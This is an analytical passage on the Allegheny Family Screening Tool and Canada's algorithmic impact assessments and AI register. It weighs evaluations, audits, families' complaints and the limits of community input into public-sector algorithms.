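Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* summarises a study by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University. They compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool's introduction with about 20,000 reported between October 2019 and March 2021. In the later period, screeners investigated slightly more reports overall, but fewer about low-risk children and considerably more about high-risk ones. After an investigation, children were less likely than before to be removed from home within six months.

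The gap between Black and white children also shrank, by 32% for investigations, 92% for case openings and 100% for removals. Only the change in case openings was statistically significant. The 2023 summary makes this clear and calls the evidence on removals "suggestive", but the county's 2024 paper repeats the 100% figure without that qualification.

Evaluators cannot easily separate the tool's effect from other changes. The county introduced new policies alongside the tool, and about a year of the later period overlapped with the Covid-19 pandemic. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince therefore also looked at reports of abuse, since the tool plays no part in those. Removals after abuse reports fell less, and the fall was not statistically significant. The county takes this as a sign that the tool helped. But a significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in another do not establish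 that the two falls differ, especially when the second group is much smaller. The evaluators would need to test the difference directly.

A separate study by Rittenhouse and colleagues did use reports unaffected by the tool as a comparison for the racial gap. They estimated that the gap in removals among investigated children fell from 4.3 to 1.2 percentage points, a statistically significant change. This is the best evidence that the tool reduced disparities compared with screeners' earlier decisions.

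A county can narrow the racial gap in investigations without investigating fewer Black families. If officials investigate 50 of every 100 Black families and 40 of every 100 white families, they can close the gap by investigating ten more of every 100 white families. An earlier evaluation found that the disparity in opened cases had shrunk mainly because the county opened more cases on white children. Whether people see that as progress depends on whether they think the county was missing children in danger or investigating too many families.

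### What the 2023 audit found

In *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), Samant, Shemtov and colleagues examined the tool for the ACLU with a researcher from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit. The county gave them records of past reports and the weights of several versions of the model. The researchers retrained the model without certain data and measured what changed.

Their first criticism is that each household receives the highest score of any child in it. If a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18, the whole family is labelled high-risk because of the eldest, even when the report is about the youngest. Each point on the scale covers about 5% of children, so about 15% score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were unrelated, the chance that at least one of three children reached 18 would be 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. Siblings' scores are related, so the true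 figure is lower, but using the highest score still tends to give larger families higher scores. Under the county's rules, the model would have labelled 33% of Black households high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. Family size did not explain this difference.

The second criticism is that the model uses data that barely improve its accuracy. Among children who were the subject of a report, Black children were almost three times as likely as white children to have a juvenile probation record. When the auditors excluded all juvenile probation data, the model's accuracy fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. Accuracy here is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen child who was later removed from home a higher score than one who was not. Excluding permanent markers, such as whether a parent had ever been in the county jail, reduced accuracy by the same amount.

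The model also used records of publicly funded mental health and addiction services, which can reveal a disability. The ACLU team found cases whose data differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had such a record. The record added up to three points to the score. The county's data don't include treatment that families pay for privately.

These findings seriously weaken the argument that accuracy justifies using disability or probation records. If several versions of a model are almost equally accurate, accuracy cannot justify choosing the one that uses those records. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) similarly notes that the tool's creators can defend using data that reflect poverty on grounds of accuracy, while their critics see this as a choice of values that others may contest.

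But the audit does not suggest that better choices of data would remove most of the racial gap. Among reports involving five or more people, the model would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others. Removing the permanent markers narrowed that gap only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. The audit measured what the model would have recommended, and screeners often disagree with the model's recommendations. Most of the tests used a version the county had replaced by the time the audit came out. Samant and colleagues asked the county for comment twice and had received none by publication.

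### Families' objections and the county's replies

In 2021, Andrew and Lauren Hackney took their seven-month-old daughter to hospital on their doctor's advice because she was not eating enough. The county took her into custody. Andrew has lasting effects from a stroke and Lauren has attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, and they suspect that the tool counted their disabilities against them. Associated Press reporters interviewed the couple and found that several child welfare tools flag parents' disabilities. Fortune (2023) published the Associated Press report that the US Justice Department was scrutinising the tool after civil rights complaints.

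According to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, the couple's lawyer says a caseworker told them that "the machine has labeled you as high-risk". The county says that no investigator or caseworker ever sees a score. These statements seem to conflict, unless the caseworker was guessing or had heard about the score from a colleague. An organisational assessor might resolve this by checking who had opened the family's record in the screening system. Either way, the case does not establish that the tool caused the removal, because the score informs only the decision to investigate.

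The lawyer says the Justice Department opened a formal investigation in February 2023. The department declined to comment, and no outcome appears to be public. Popular Science's *The DOJ is investigating an AI tool that could be hurting families* reports that a county spokesman said he knew of no complaints to the Justice Department and would not discuss wider criticism. In response to the charge of disability discrimination, Putnam-Hornstein said that every child welfare risk assessment she knows of considers parents' mental health and substance use. Erin Dalton, who directs the county department, told reporters that workers should not have to make about 15,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information", according to NCJA, an American criminal justice association.

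The county replied most fully in its 2024 paper, which describes seven discussion groups that Stapleton and colleagues held with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. The participants feared wider surveillance and racial bias, wanted families to have more say, and thought the county would do more good by giving the money to families. The county calls these "concerns about the AFST that did not appear justified" and sets out to close the gap between perception and reality.

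This partly supports and partly contradicts Pandey and Saxena's argument. An official document, apparently one of their 22, did record a fundamental objection to the tool. But the county filed the objection under misunderstandings, where no one had to answer it. Evidence on racial gaps is a fair reply to the fear of bias, but it has no bearing on whether families should have more say or whether the money was well spent. The county could have addressed the spending question by reporting that the project's $1.19 million came to about $75 for each of the 15,768 reports the hotline received in 2017. Some people would still have preferred to give the money to families, but they would have known how much was involved.

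The tool remains in use, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The page describes the score as an estimate of a child's risk of "experiencing harm", but the model predicts whether a court will remove the child. Harm and removal are related, and the developers found that children with the highest score went to hospital for self-inflicted injuries about 20 times as often as those with the lowest. But only 0.65% of the highest-scoring children went to hospital for such injuries, and courts can also remove children who would not have been harmed.

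### Why the studies reached different verdicts

| Study | Question | Comparison | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | What changed after the county introduced the tool? | Similar children before and after | Fewer removals and narrower racial gaps, some of them uncertain |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Did the tool reduce racial gaps? | Reports that the tool did not affect | Yes |
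| Samant and colleagues | What do the design choices do? | Other versions of the model | They label more Black households high-risk, and some data add almost no accuracy |
| Stapleton and colleagues | What do families and professionals think of such tools? | None | Mostly negative |

Another study, by Cheng and colleagues, found that following the tool's recommendations exactly would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which screeners investigated Black and white children. The screeners' own judgement reduced it to 9%. This finding and the apparently conflicting one by Rittenhouse and colleagues can both be right. Suppose the gap was 13 points when screeners worked alone, would be 20 if they followed the tool exactly, and is 9 when they use it with discretion. The tool has then reduced the gap in practice, even though its recommendations are more skewed than the screeners' own decisions.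 In that case, a policy that made it harder to overrule the tool could widen the gap again. In 2019 the county said it was considering stronger measures to make decisions match the very high and very low scores.

None of these studies shows whether a county should score families this way at all. Better data would help people make that decision, but those being scored have a vote in it only if the county gives them one.

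### Canada's impact assessments and AI register

Canada requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated decision system. The current questionnaire has 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation. Most have fixed answers, for example on whether the system affects access to services or uses sensitive personal data. Each answer carries a weight, and the total places the system at one of four impact levels, which determines the safeguards it needs. The questionnaire makes departments comparable and is hard to skip, but the score leaves out any harm that its questions don't cover.

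In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied the system that Canada's immigration department uses to sort temporary visa applications by risk. They compared the department's assessment of the system, and a peer review by the National Research Council, with discussions among applicants on Reddit. They found three mismatches. The department describes the system as transparent, but applicants try to work out how officials decide by comparing their cases. The assessment describes one procedure for everyone, while applicants' experiences depend heavily on their nationality. The assessment also gives little attention to the harm caused by waiting. For example, an applicant who hears nothing for months may miss a parent's last weeks, even if she eventually gets the visa.

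Reddit users are not a random sample of applicants. People with a refusal or a long delay have more reason to post than those whose visas arrived on time, and people who do not use English-language forums are largely missing. Applicants also cannot see which software handled their case. The department has a separate tool, Chinook, which summarises files for officers, and a complaint about a generic refusal letter may have nothing to do with the sorting system. The posts are good evidence that the questionnaire should cover delay, but they do not reliably show how many people the system delays.

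In November 2025 the Canadian government published a register of its AI systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies, and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The entries describe what each system can do, but give little information about the staff who interpret its outputs, their training or how uncertain the results are. Das and colleagues conclude that the register presents AI as reliable equipment rather than as a source of decisions that people might want to challenge.

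Calling a system "internal" can mislead readers about whom it affects. A register that classified systems by their users would list Allegheny County's tool as internal because only hotline staff use it, although it helps determine whose home an investigator visits. Das and colleagues list fields including the developer, the data sources and the primary users, but none for whom the system affects, whether anyone consulted those people or what they objected to. Adding these three fields would take little work, and readers could then at least see which departments had left them blank.

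### When input did change a system

When Allegheny County rebuilt its model in 2018, hotline screeners wanted the new version to take account of the allegation in the current report. The county had deliberately left this out because it thought screeners could judge the allegation themselves and the model was better at assessing long-term risk. To increase the screeners' confidence in the score, the county "yielded", as it put it, to their request. It also dropped a second prediction, partly because the scores made little sense to the screeners.

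The screeners had leverage because the county would have wasted its money if staff ignored the tool. Under the first version, supervisors approved investigations in only 61% of the cases that the tool had marked as mandatory. Families cannot ignore the tool, and the county attributes no comparable change to a request from them. Amsterdam's welfare recipients did get age removed from Smart Check, but not the halt they had asked for.

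Outside pressure has sometimes achieved more. In 2014, before Oakland had its commission, months of protest led the city council to limit the Domain Awareness Center to the port instead of extending it across the city. The recruitment firm HireVue stopped using facial analysis only after an outside complaint. Oregon dropped its child welfare screening tool in 2022, although it is unclear how much families' objections contributed.

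These cases suggest that community input usually fails to change decisions because officials have the power to override it, not because the paperwork is inadequate. In Detroit and Amsterdam, officials knew that people wanted them to stop and continued anyway. A required vote might have changed that, but a better form would not have. Pandey and Saxena's recommendations largely fit this explanation. They call for independent review bodies, a duty on agencies to justify their systems, and a yearly review as a condition of continued use. They also want agencies to publish every demand not to deploy a system, which would make it harder to dismiss such demands quietly.

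Pandey and Saxena say that a single well-designed process would disprove their theory if it made a deployed public system truly accountable to a community without outside legal authority. They found none in the research they reviewed. But they chose their three cases to illustrate different forms of the problem, and all three involved organised opposition. Their test also excludes cases where officials abandoned a system before deployment because people objected, which are the clearest successes and probably the least documented.

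A fairer test would begin with a list of every system on which a group of cities had consulted residents, including those the cities never used. Independent observers would record what people asked for at each meeting. Researchers would then check whether each request appeared in the official record, received an answer and led to a change. If officials recorded requests for adjustments far more often than requests to stop, that would support the theory of a filter. If they recorded both equally often but acted only on the adjustments, the cities would need to change who makes the decision.
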